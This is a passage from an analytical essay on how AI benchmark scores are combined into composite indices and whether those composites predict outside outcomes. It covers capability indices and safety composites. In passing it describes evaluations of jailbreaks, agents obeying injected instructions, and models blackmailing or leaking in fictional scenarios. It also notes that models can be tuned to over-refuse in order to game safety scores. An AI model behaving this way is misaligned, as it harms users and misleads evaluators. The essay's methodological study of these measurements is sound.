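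The earlier break-even formula still applies, with each benchmark's correlation with the outcome in place of its separation. The plain average of k standardized benchmarks beats the best one only if their average correlation with the outcome, divided by the best one's, exceeds √((1 + (k − 1)r)/k), where r is their average correlation with one another. All these correlations are taken across all the models compared, and the formula doesn't require normal distributions. Perhaps a few dozen models have both the benchmark scores and a measured outcome, so the data are limited by the number of models rather than by the number of events, as they were in the clinical studies.

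### The outcome has to lie outside the suite

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared 15 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between them and a median correlation of 0.90 between single benchmarks and its own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch expected the higher figure because the index includes all 15 benchmarks. If 15 measures correlate with one another at 0.73, each correlates with their plain average at 0.86, which accounts for most of the agreement with the index. This would be true even if the benchmarks measured nothing useful, so the agreement isn't evidence that they do.

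*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) shows that an AI judge's ranking of models can agree much more closely with another ranking from the same judge than with human votes. The judge ranked models by comparing each with one fixed opponent. For twelve of the opponents tried, Kendall's tau (a rank correlation) was 0.90 to 0.96 between this ranking and the one from the full set of pairwise comparisons, but only 0.43 to 0.54 between this ranking and the one from human votes. Tau runs lower than an ordinary correlation (for bell-curve scores, a tau of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.7), but the gap is still wide.

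Human preference, success on real tasks and a benchmark left out of the composite can serve as outside outcomes. Human preference data come mostly from sites such as Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers. According to *SlopBench* (2026), Garbacea and colleagues ranked models separately for each of 115 voters. The average correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking was 0.04 by one rating method and 0.43 by another. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since one person casts few votes, but the overall ranking may match the preferences of few users.

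Noise in the outcome lowers the composite's correlation and the single benchmark's by the same factor. It doesn't change which one is better, but it makes the difference harder to detect.

### How two current composites work

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a latent factor score, and the unseen quantity it estimates is capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They model a score as

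score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped logistic curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimated C for 179 models, and D and α for 38 benchmarks, by finding the values that best reproduced 1,324 published scores. A complete table would have held 6,802 scores, so about 80% were missing. A plain average doesn't work with so many gaps, but the index can compare two models that were never scored on the same benchmark, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks.

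The index has since changed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a Bayesian version that also estimates uncertainty, and Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model needs at least four results to receive a score, and developers can inflate the index by optimizing for particular benchmarks.

The calculation doesn't use any outside outcome. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that each benchmark's influence depends partly on arbitrary choices. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

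The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average with weights chosen by the company that publishes it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists these components for version 5.0.1:

| Category (25% each) | Evaluations and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
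| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

These weights apply to unstandardized scores, so tests on which models vary widely have more influence than their weights suggest. For example, AA-Briefcase, which simulates long office projects, produces an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, which Artificial Analysis converts by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Dividing by 4,000 instead would halve the test's influence on the ranking without changing its official weight of 15%.

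Artificial Analysis is confident that its index is a more useful summary of language models than any other metric. That may be true, but only a test against an outcome outside the index could show it. The test would also have to use a single version of the index, because the evaluations change between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 in August 2026, and version 5.0.1 uses a different set of evaluations.

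A total can also hide large differences between its components. In a gallery of model results, Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with a total of 26.0 and component scores of 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. For someone who needs a coding assistant, the coding score is probably more useful than the total.

Both organizations publish narrower indices for this reason. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights capabilities by how often each comes up in a profession's real tasks. Its finance and accounting index, for example, gives 30% to multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge. These weights come from prior knowledge of the job, so they can't overfit, but whether they predict success in the job still has to be tested.

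### What saturation does to a component

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading models score close to the maximum.

On the logistic curve, the slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of questions a model gets right. At 95% correct, the same difference in capability produces only 19% of the score difference it would produce at 50%. Random variation in the score shrinks too, but by less, so the benchmark would need about five times as many questions to measure capability as precisely as it does at 50%. Wrong answer keys also matter more at high scores, where they may account for most of a good model's few remaining errors.

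In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo2-7B on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, throughout its training. Over the last 30% of training, its accuracy on 500 random questions fluctuated without a clear upward trend. When the researchers instead chose questions to suit the model's current level and accounted for their difficulty in scoring, its score kept improving to the end. The benchmark still contained useful questions, but the easy ones obscured their effect on plain accuracy.

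How a saturated benchmark affects a composite depends on the combining rule. In a plain average, it has little effect on the ranking, whatever its official weight, because its scores hardly vary between models. Standardizing the scores restores its full influence by magnifying the small remaining variation, much of which is noise. The Epoch index handles saturation better because, for benchmarks with the same slope, a one-point change in a score near 95% moves the estimated capability about a fifth as much as a one-point change near 50%.

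Saturation also limits how long any one benchmark can remain the best. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks with steep curves saturate quickly, while shallower ones separate models over a wider range. A researcher who picks the best benchmark using last year's models may find that this year's models all score near its maximum. A composite that links easy and hard tests can cover both years' models, which is a good reason to use one for long-term trends even if it predicts no better than the best single benchmark among current models.

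On a new benchmark, nearly every model may score close to zero, so the test can't separate them either. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of such tests.

### How far benchmarks overlap

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measured overlap on the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, which scored 4,576 models on six benchmarks. They used principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of the scores, ordered by how much of the variation between models each captures. If λ is the variance along each component, their "effective dimensionality" is

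(Σλ)²/Σλ²

Effective dimensionality equals 1 if all the variation lies along one component and 6 if six components share it equally. For the leaderboard it was 1.7. Two of the benchmarks, BBH (a set of reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (a knowledge test), ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Removing MMLU-Pro changed the effective dimensionality by less than 0.02, while removing IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, changed it by 0.30, the most of any benchmark.

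An effective dimensionality of 1.7 overstates what averaging can gain. For k benchmarks with equal spreads and equal correlations, the measure equals k/(1 + (k − 1)r²). A value of 1.7 for six benchmarks implies a correlation of about 0.72, close to the 0.73 that Epoch found in its own collection. For prediction, by the earlier formula, the six benchmarks are equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones. If each benchmark correlated at 0.70 with some outcome, the average of all six would correlate with it at 0.80. The average beats the best of the six only if the benchmarks' mean correlation with the outcome is more than 88% of the best one's.

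Because the benchmarks overlap, most weightings produce a similar broad ranking, but they can put different models first. Sha and Zhao drew 10,000 sets of random weights, and the model that led under equal weights lost first place in 38% of them. It still lost first place in 12% when the weights stayed close to equal. That model ranked 441st on MATH, a set of competition math problems.

Sha and Zhao's preprint has placeholder entries in its reference list and some numbers that differ between text and captions. But its finding that BBH and MMLU-Pro are near-duplicates looks solid, since their correlation stayed between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven subsets of models. Effective dimensionality does not measure usefulness. IFEval is the most distinctive of the six benchmarks, but whether its distinctive part predicts anything depends on the outcome.

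*Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) described models by a few principal components of their benchmark scores and related these to the computing power used in training. Ho and colleagues later dropped the assumption about computing power. They also describe Burnham's (2025) analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variance. The first was a *general factor*, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among a set of measures. The second, which Burnham called "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common in Anthropic's Claude models.

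If benchmarks overlap this much, a few of them should predict the others. Smola tested this in *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) on several collections of scores. He chose benchmarks using one group of models, then used them to predict held-out models' scores on the rest. The table gives R², the share of the variance in those scores that the predictions explained. The results are for his rule of picking the benchmarks that jointly explain the most variance.

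| Collection | Models | One benchmark | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 subjects of the knowledge test MMLU | 5,452 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 56 text-embedding tasks | 263 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards | 118 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 49 benchmarks from papers and model cards | 83 | −0.14 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

Several benchmarks together predicted better than one, but on MMLU a single subject was nearly enough. Smola fitted separate weights for each benchmark he predicted, so these results favor combining more than a test of a plain average would.

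The last row shows that correlations estimated from small samples can mislead. Only a third of that table was filled in, so few pairs of benchmarks had enough models in common to estimate a correlation. With five benchmarks, the estimated correlations implied an R² of 0.76, but the actual R² on held-out models was −0.09, worse than guessing the average every time. On MMLU, the implied and actual R² were both 0.92.

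Smola also found that benchmarks chosen without regard to a group of tasks predicted scores on that group no better than randomly chosen benchmarks. A suite can therefore predict scores on its own benchmarks well but fail to predict an outcome unlike any of them. In an earlier version of his paper, Smola recommended a different selection rule, but he withdrew the recommendation after finding that the rule's apparent advantage came from rounding errors that broke an exact tie.

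### The correlation depends on which models are compared

Sha and Zhao found that scores on MATH and MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, correlate at about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard. Among 111 models with 14 to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a measure of its size), the correlation was −0.68, meaning that models with higher MATH scores tended to have lower MuSR scores.

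How the models were selected probably explains more of the reversal than their size does, though Sha and Zhao attribute most of it to size. The 111 models belong to a hand-picked set of 188, which over-represents well-known models. In Sha and Zhao's figures, the correlation within that set was −0.64 before adjustment for size and −0.63 after. Across the full leaderboard, it was still +0.32 after adjustment.

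Selecting models by overall quality can turn a positive correlation between two benchmarks negative, even when the skills they test don't conflict. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.5 and their scores follow bell curves. Among the top half of models by total score, the correlation is only 0.04. Among the top tenth it is −0.33, because a model in that group with a modest score on one test must have a very high score on the other. Studies of "frontier" or "well-known" models involve this kind of selection.

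The negative correlation would matter to someone choosing only among those models. If two standardized benchmarks have a correlation of r, each correlates with their plain average at √((1 + r)/2). This is 0.87 when r is 0.5 but only 0.42 when r is −0.64, so the average would then be a poor measure of either skill.

A narrower range of models also lowers the correlation with the outcome. Suppose six benchmarks and the outcome all correlate with one another at 0.73, only because they share a general factor. The average of the six then correlates with the outcome at 0.83. If a buyer considers only models of similar quality, halving the standard deviation of the general factor, the correlation drops to 0.40 for one benchmark and 0.57 for the average. The composite's lead grows from 0.10 to 0.17 because variation specific to each benchmark now makes up more of its score, and averaging reduces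 that variation.

The composite predicts better than a single benchmark only if what each benchmark measures that the others don't is unrelated to the outcome. If the buyer wants a coding assistant and only one benchmark tests coding, the coding skill it measures may be what separates two models of similar general ability.

On the real leaderboard, Sha and Zhao sorted the models by total score and calculated the effective dimensionality in groups of 500. It fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 among good but not leading ones, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. The best models seem to differ in more ways than those in the tier below, perhaps because their developers pursued different goals. The overlap between benchmarks measured on one tier may therefore be wrong for another.

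### Telling two correlations apart

Suppose a composite correlates with the outcome at 0.80 and the best single benchmark at 0.75. Both correlations come from the same models, so a test of the difference between them has to account for the correlation between the composite and the benchmark, as DeLong's test does for two AUCs. James Steiger described the usual method for this test in 1980.

1. Convert each correlation r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose sampling error hardly depends on the true correlation. Here 0.80 becomes 1.099 and 0.75 becomes 0.973, a difference of 0.126.
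2. Calculate s, the correlation between the sampling errors of the two z values. If a is the average of the two correlations with the outcome and q is the correlation between the predictors, then s = [q(1 − 2a²) − ½a²(1 − 2a² − q²)]/(1 − a²)². With q at 0.9, s is 0.77.
3. With n models, calculate Z = (z₁ − z₂)√(n − 3)/√(2 − 2s) and compare it with ±1.96, as in DeLong's test.

If the observed correlations are exactly 0.80 and 0.75, the difference between them becomes significant at 116 models. A study needs about 233 models to have an 80% chance of a significant result when those are the true correlations. The next table gives the number of models needed in other cases, all with 80% power.

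| Correlations with the outcome | Predictors correlate at 0.7 | At 0.9 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.78 | 3,320 | 1,350 | 710 |
| 0.80 and 0.75 | 580 | 233 | 123 |
| 0.80 and 0.70 | 165 | 66 | 36 |

The middle column is the most realistic for a composite and one of its parts, given Epoch's median correlation of 0.90. Few studies could include the 233 models it requires, since Ho and colleagues had only 179 in their whole dataset. A noisy outcome requires even more. If noise reduces the two correlations from 0.80 and 0.75 to 0.64 and 0.60, the study needs about 590 models.

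### Models of one family are not independent

Steiger's test treats the models as an independent random sample, but developers release models in families that share training data and methods and often differ only in size. Many other models are adapted from an existing one. Some tables also list the same model several times, with different settings for how long it reasons.

Ho and colleagues found clear signs that models from the same family share strengths and weaknesses. Claude models did better on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified than expected from their general capability. Several did worse than expected on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better. Data from ten Claude models would therefore be largely redundant as evidence about whether a coding benchmark predicts some outcome better than an average of benchmarks does.

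A formula from survey research roughly corrects for correlation within model families. If each family has g members and their contributions to the result correlate at c, then n models are equivalent to about n/(1 + (g − 1)c) independent ones. With five members per family and c at 0.6, 233 models are equivalent to about 69, and the chance of detecting the difference between 0.80 and 0.75 falls from 80% to about 32%. Ignoring the families would also make a difference look more certain than it is, because the standard error would be too small.

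The simplest remedy is to keep one model from each family. Using all the models but resampling whole families when estimating the uncertainty discards less data. Cross-validation should also hold out whole families, because models in a family are similar and testing a score on relatives of the models it was tuned on is not an independent test. Smola repeated his analysis this way. His preferred selection rules still did best on the three larger collections, but predictions were usually less accurate for a family left out of the training data.

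The same problem affects studies of a model during training. Hofmann and colleagues had 2,802 pairs of a benchmark and a training checkpoint, but these came from only six models.

### Tests on an outside outcome

Few published studies seem to test whether a composite of benchmarks predicts an outside outcome better than a single benchmark does. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing Benchmarks*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) checked 160 benchmark scores against human ratings. More than 2,000 paid annotators compared answers from Llama 2 chat models with answers from GPT-3.5 in about 13,000 conversations, with at least three annotators rating each conversation. Most benchmarks correlated strongly with most kinds of human rating, but their correlations with ratings of safety and of resistance to manipulation were mostly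 negative.

But the study covered only four models, all from one family and differing in size. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so if 160 benchmarks ranked them at random, about 7 would match the human ranking exactly. With only four models, even a correlation of 0.94 isn't significant at the 5% level. More annotators make each model's rating more precise but don't increase the number of models.

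Schaeffer and colleagues also predicted the ratings by a regression on about 150 benchmark scores, fitting it to three models and testing it on the fourth. The predictions were close, but with four sizes of one model, anything that rises smoothly with size would predict well. The authors caution against over-interpreting the result because the sample is so small. They also report that three dimensions capture the pattern of correlations, and they read this as a sign of a few underlying abilities, but data from four models can't show more than three dimensions, however many abilities the models have. The study doesn't compare a composite with the best single benchmark, and four models would have been too few to settle the question.

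Hofmann and colleagues used a second benchmark as the outcome, checking, for example, whether a model's rank on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, predicted its rank on MMLU. Weighting the questions by difficulty and by how well they separate models reduced the average error from 16.9 ranks to 10.6 with 100 random questions per benchmark, and from 9.1 to 8.4 with 500. They also tried placing all six of their benchmarks on one ability scale, which worked less well than a separate scale for each. This is some evidence for using a single benchmark, but the test favored it because they had paired benchmarks that measure the same ability.

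The most direct comparison comes from Ho and colleagues. They predicted models' time horizons, as measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. For each predictor, Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest.

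| Predictor | R² for the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Capability index | 0.85 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 0.75 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), about 10 models | 0.97 |
| Median of the 18 benchmarks with enough data | 0.62 |

The index clearly did better than a typical benchmark, but it is uncertain whether it beat the best one. Six individual benchmarks had a higher R² than the index, but each shared at most 13 models with METR's data, about half as many as the index did. A 60/40 split of 13 models leaves five for testing, and FrontierMath's R² of 0.97 may be based on four. Ho and colleagues rightly put little weight on that result.

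The lead over GPQA Diamond is also too small to be sure of. The index's R² of 0.85 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92, and GPQA Diamond's 0.75 to about 0.87. If the index and GPQA Diamond correlate at 0.9 and both were scored on the same 26 or so models, Steiger's test gives a Z of 1.5 and a p-value of 0.13. With only the ten or so models kept for testing, the p-value is about 0.40. A study would need about 80 independent models to detect a difference this size with 80% power. Ho and colleagues were testing their own index, although they published the code.

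Release date also complicates the comparison. Ho and colleagues found that the index rises steadily over time, and METR's time horizons have risen too, so any measure that rises with release date would correlate well with the time horizons. Their comparison doesn't include release date as a predictor. Someone choosing among models released in the same few months needs to know which score predicts best within that group. Scores vary much less there, and correlations across several years of progress are a poor guide.

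## Safety scores built from several evaluations

A model that does well on one capability benchmark usually does well on the others, so averaging these benchmarks rarely combines conflicting scores, but averaging safety evaluations can. One safety test may count how often a model refuses harmful requests, such as writing malware, and another may count how often it answers harmless questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. A model that refuses more requests tends to do better on the first test and worse on the second.

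### Which way the parts point

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from up to 192 language models to the 5,255 questions in eight safety benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The other three cover over-refusal, truthfulness and health questions where the harm depends on context. The researchers estimated each model's level on each benchmark by applying the Epoch index's S-shaped curve to single questions instead of whole benchmarks.

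They then looked for fewer dimensions behind the eight levels, using the 134 models with complete data. One dimension explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three 77%. They called the three dimensions refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but consider it firmly established only that there are at least two.

The average correlation between the eight levels was 0.10, compared with 0.73 for Epoch's capability benchmarks. Strong positive and negative correlations cancel in this average. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two of the refusal tests, correlate at 0.89, but both have correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, the over-refusal test, which gives credit for answering harmless requests. The formula for equivalent numbers counts eight parts with a correlation of 0.10 as 4.7 independent ones, which makes these parts look better suited to a composite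 than they are.

If a tester standardizes these three scores and averages them, the average correlates at about 0.85 with each refusal test and at −0.32 with OR-Bench-Hard. Models that are better at answering harmless requests therefore tend to get a lower safety score, even though a third of the score is meant to reward that ability.

The full set of eight includes five refusal tests and only one over-refusal test. Suppose a model refuses 80% of the harmful requests in each of the five and answers 80% of the harmless ones in the other. If its developer makes it refuse everything, it gains 20 points on each refusal test and loses 80 on the over-refusal test. Although the model is now useless, its average over all eight rises by 2.5 points if the other two scores don't change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn about this incentive and conclude that combining scores always involves deciding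 how much each kind of error matters.

They also tried reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raised the score. They tested how coherent each composite was by selecting 25 questions for each model and checking how well the resulting ranking of new models matched the full composite's ranking.

| Composite | Average correlation between parts | Agreement of 25 questions with the full score |
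|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard | −0.18 | 0.79 |
| The same three, OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight, none reversed | 0.10 | 0.79 |

Reversing one score turned a muddled composite into the most coherent one in the study. But that composite measures strictness, so a model gets full marks for refusing even a harmless request, such as one for a soup recipe. The last column compares each composite only with a shorter version of itself, so it doesn't show whether the composite predicts harm.

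Whether to reverse OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging depends on the outcome. Suppose the outcome is how well a model withholds help from people with harmful aims, and a refusal test correlates with it at 0.70. If OR-Bench-Hard is related to this outcome only through strictness, its correlation with the outcome is about −0.50. Averaging the two tests as published gives a correlation of 0.26, and reversing OR-Bench-Hard first gives 0.65. The refusal test alone does better than either average because the best weight for OR-Bench-Hard in this case is zero.

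The answer changes if the outcome also includes how well the model serves ordinary users. Suppose each test then correlates with the outcome at only 0.30, and the tests correlate with each other at −0.72. Their plain average correlates with the outcome at 0.80. Strictness raises one score and lowers the other, so averaging mostly cancels it and leaves the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This is a very good argument for averaging one refusal test with one over-refusal test, but it doesn't support averaging five refusal tests with one over-refusal test.

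### Tests with the same label

A tester might try to avoid such conflicts by combining only tests of the same concept. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked whether such tests agree. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety, and grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured. They dropped four benchmarks on which the leading models barely differed and four that penalized models for the format of their answers, leaving 48.

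Capability benchmarks in the same group ranked models similarly, but many correlations between safety benchmarks were close to zero or negative within the groups for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content.

Sharing a scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than sharing a concept did. Desai and colleagues ran a regression with both as predictors, classing formats as multiple choice, free text matched against a fixed answer, or free text graded by another language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they only distinguished benchmarks graded by a language model from all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and concept no longer predicted the correlation.

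The dimensions that Fonseca Rivera's team found also correspond to how the benchmarks are scored. All four benchmarks on the strictness dimension use a language model as the judge. The two on the contextual-harm dimension are the only ones scored by searching answers for set phrases, and the two on the truthfulness dimension use other kinds of trained scorer. With eight benchmarks this could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about the dimensions' names, which the team does not treat as validated.

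If several tests share a judge, averaging them does not remove the judge's errors. Those errors may be larger for some models than for others. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, tested twelve models with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. One person rechecked about 80 answers per model. The more often jailbreaks worked on a model, the less that person agreed with the automatic judge, with a correlation of −0.96. The judge was therefore least reliable on the models most vulnerable to jailbreaks, and adding another test with the same judge would not fix this.

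An evaluation can also measure something other than what it is named for. BBQ is a bias benchmark that describes a situation and asks a question the text may not answer. For example, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym and is asked who is strong. It might answer "John" because of bias or because of poor reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, so a composite that relies on it may contain little information about bias.

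A composite can be sound even when its parts correlate weakly. Desai and colleagues cite the Apgar score for newborn babies, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. NEWS2, the hospital early warning score, works similarly, and the break-even formula favors parts that overlap little. But each part has to help predict the outcome. Researchers could check NEWS2 against deaths, whereas a safety composite often has no outcome to check against. Without one, nobody can tell whether its weakly correlated parts complement each other or merely measure unrelated things.

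### Four agent tests and two outside outcomes

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did compare safety tests with outcomes outside them. They studied agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, and ran up to 22 models on four benchmarks:

- R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's past actions are safe.
- InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads.
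- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks.

The apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm among the first seven models disappeared with 18 models, where the rank correlation was +0.02. Among the first seven, the models that were best at recognizing safe records tended to do worst on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Two unrelated rankings of seven models will show a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. The estimate from 18 models is also uncertain, because leaving out one developer's models could move it anywhere from −0.22 to +0.39.

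A tester who set a composite's weights from the first seven models might have given one of the two tests a negative weight.

One link to an outside test was strong. Across 19 models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to a separate set of jailbreak prompts, after adjustment for scores on two knowledge benchmarks, though the 95% interval was wide (0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so Wang and colleagues interpret the link as agreement between two measures of the same behavior rather than as evidence about safety in general.

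They did not test composites, but their published correlations are enough to calculate roughly how a plain average of the three widely run benchmarks would have done. The second outcome in the table is how often a model avoided blackmailing people or leaking information in fictional scenarios.

| Score | Correlation with resisting jailbreaks | Correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks |
|---|---|---|
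| R-Judge (recognizing safe records) | −0.11 | 0.37 |
| InjecAgent | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| AgentHarm | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| Plain average of the three, calculated | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The average predicts jailbreaks noticeably worse than AgentHarm alone, because AgentHarm measures nearly the same thing as the outcome and the other two parts dilute it. The average predicts blackmail and leaks slightly better than any single part, as all three have weak positive correlations with the outcome. With about 20 models, neither difference is close to significant (Steiger's test, p ≈ 0.2 and 0.6). The calculation also mixes correlations from slightly different sets of models, and only the correlations with the outcomes were adjusted for knowledge.

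Here too, the result depends on how the rival component is chosen. Anyone could have picked AgentHarm in advance for the jailbreak outcome, since the two tests are so alike. But Wang and colleagues also predicted that AgentHarm would be the component related to blackmail and leaks, and there it was the weakest of the three, at 0.13 compared with 0.45 for the average. A composite is therefore attractive in practice when nobody knows which test matters.

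A flaw inside one part can also carry over into the total. The main published metric for R-Judge is F1, which combines a model's sensitivity to unsafe records with its positive predictive value. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a model that calls everything unsafe gets an F1 of

2π/(1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so labeling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones. Averaging the shares of safe and unsafe records judged correctly would give the same blanket labeling only 0.50. Using F1 in a composite would favor indiscriminately cautious models, as including too many refusal tests would.

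### How much of the score is capability

A high safety score may partly reflect a model's general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) reported that many safety benchmarks rank models in much the same order as a general capability score does. A developer could therefore present gains in capability as progress in safety.

Averaging safety tests can produce a score that correlates more strongly with general capability than any single test does. Suppose five tests each correlate with capability at 0.60 and have nothing else in common. Any two of them then correlate at 0.36, and their average correlates with capability at 0.86. The composite is largely a capability score, even though most of the variation in each test has other causes. A latent factor score would have the same problem.

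Newer evidence suggests that the link with capability varies by benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that their ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks all correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another, but privacy and unsafe behavior correlated negatively with capability. A composite of ethics and privacy tests might therefore obscure their dependence on capability, because the two correlations would partly cancel.

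Wang and colleagues found that the choice of metric changed how strongly R-Judge correlated with MMLU, the knowledge benchmark, even though the models' answers were the same. The correlation was 0.71 when they used the average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, and 0.16 when they counted only the safe records that models recognized.

The correlation between knowledge and the outside outcomes also varied with the set of models. Among the first 21 models, those with more knowledge tended to be worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks (a correlation of −0.44). Among 40 models, including newer ones, the correlation was only −0.16. For jailbreak resistance, the correlation with knowledge was 0.08 among 21 models and 0.34 among 41. Both changes could be due to chance, so capability has no settled relationship with either outcome.

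If more capable models cause less harm, a safety score could reasonably reflect capability. But the safety tests are then worth running only if the safety score predicts harm better than a capability score does. A safety composite therefore has to outperform both its best single component and an ordinary capability score.

There is room to improve on capability alone, because the share of scenarios in which a model avoided blackmail and leaks ranged from 1% to 100% among the more capable models that Wang and colleagues tested. But models from the same developer again tended to resemble each other.

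### Counting one result twice

Pal's study of jailbreaks also includes a composite score, but only as a description for readers who want a single number. It has four parts: how often jailbreaks succeed, how often the model gives incoherent replies, how much jailbreaks raise the success rate above that of plain harmful requests, and the gap between success rates for two kinds of harm.

The first and third parts correlate at 0.996. The success rate for plain requests varied by only 15 percentage points between models, while the rate with jailbreaks varied by 61, so subtracting the plain rate from the jailbreak rate leaves the ranking almost unchanged. Pal points out that the composite therefore counts attack success twice, giving it about half the weight rather than the quarter implied by four equal parts.

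If the other two parts were unrelated to attack success and to each other, a plain average of the four would correlate with attack success at 0.82. Removing the duplicate would lower this to 0.58. The outcome determines whether the double weight does harm. In the invented medical case, the best combination counted weight loss four times as heavily as fatigue, so a heavy weight on the best predictor can be right. The objection to the double weight is that nobody chose it based on an outcome.

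The same thing can happen less visibly in a suite that includes HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which correlate at 0.89, or several versions of one test. A correlation matrix of the parts makes it easy to spot.

Pal's composite also depends on which models are in the comparison. Each of its four parts runs from 0 for the worst of the twelve models to 100 for the best. The composite is the geometric mean of the parts (the fourth root of their product), so a zero on any part makes the composite zero. The smallest Qwen model scores 0 and Llama-3.2-1B scores about 20. Without that Qwen model, Llama-3.2-1B would have the highest jailbreak success rate, and its composite would drop to 0 with no change in its behavior.

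### Averages and single failures

An average is a *compensatory rule*, meaning that a good result on one part can offset a bad result on another. Under a single-failure rule, by contrast, a model fails if it does badly enough on any one part. A geometric mean lies between the two. A model that scores 80, 80, 80 and 20 has an ordinary average of 65 and a geometric mean of 57, and it would fail under a single-failure rule with a minimum score of 50.

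The safety frameworks published by large AI developers generally set a separate threshold for each danger, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Under these frameworks, a model that crosses one threshold needs stronger safeguards, even if it does well on other evaluations.

The main argument for such thresholds is that a model that helps someone make a pathogen doesn't become safer by also being truthful. An average can hide a weakness in one area, as Pal's results show. Jailbreaks succeeded on Qwen2.5-7B 51% of the time overall, but 76% of the time for fraud and 25% for requests related to chemical, biological and similar weapons. A buyer who saw only the 51% could underestimate the model's weakness on fraud and overestimate it on weapons. Separate thresholds also stop a developer from offsetting a dangerous result with easy gains on other tests.

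Averaging works better than a single-failure rule when the tests are noisy measures of one underlying quality, or when the harms are small and add up. Several mediocre results can then reveal a problem that no single test shows clearly. A single-failure rule ignores near misses, so it treats a model that barely passes eight tests like one that passes them all easily.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a company runs eight safety tests whose scores follow bell curves, and sets each rule to wrongly stop 5% of safe models. One kind of dangerous model is bad in a single area, and a test of that area alone would catch 80% of such models at the same false-alarm rate. The other kind scores 0.8 standard deviations worse than safe models on every test.

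| Dangerous model | Correlation between tests | Caught by the average | Caught by the single-failure rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad in one area | 0 | 22% | 52% |
| Bad in one area | 0.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Slightly worse everywhere | 0 | 73% | 31% |
| Slightly worse everywhere | 0.5 | 28% | 24% |

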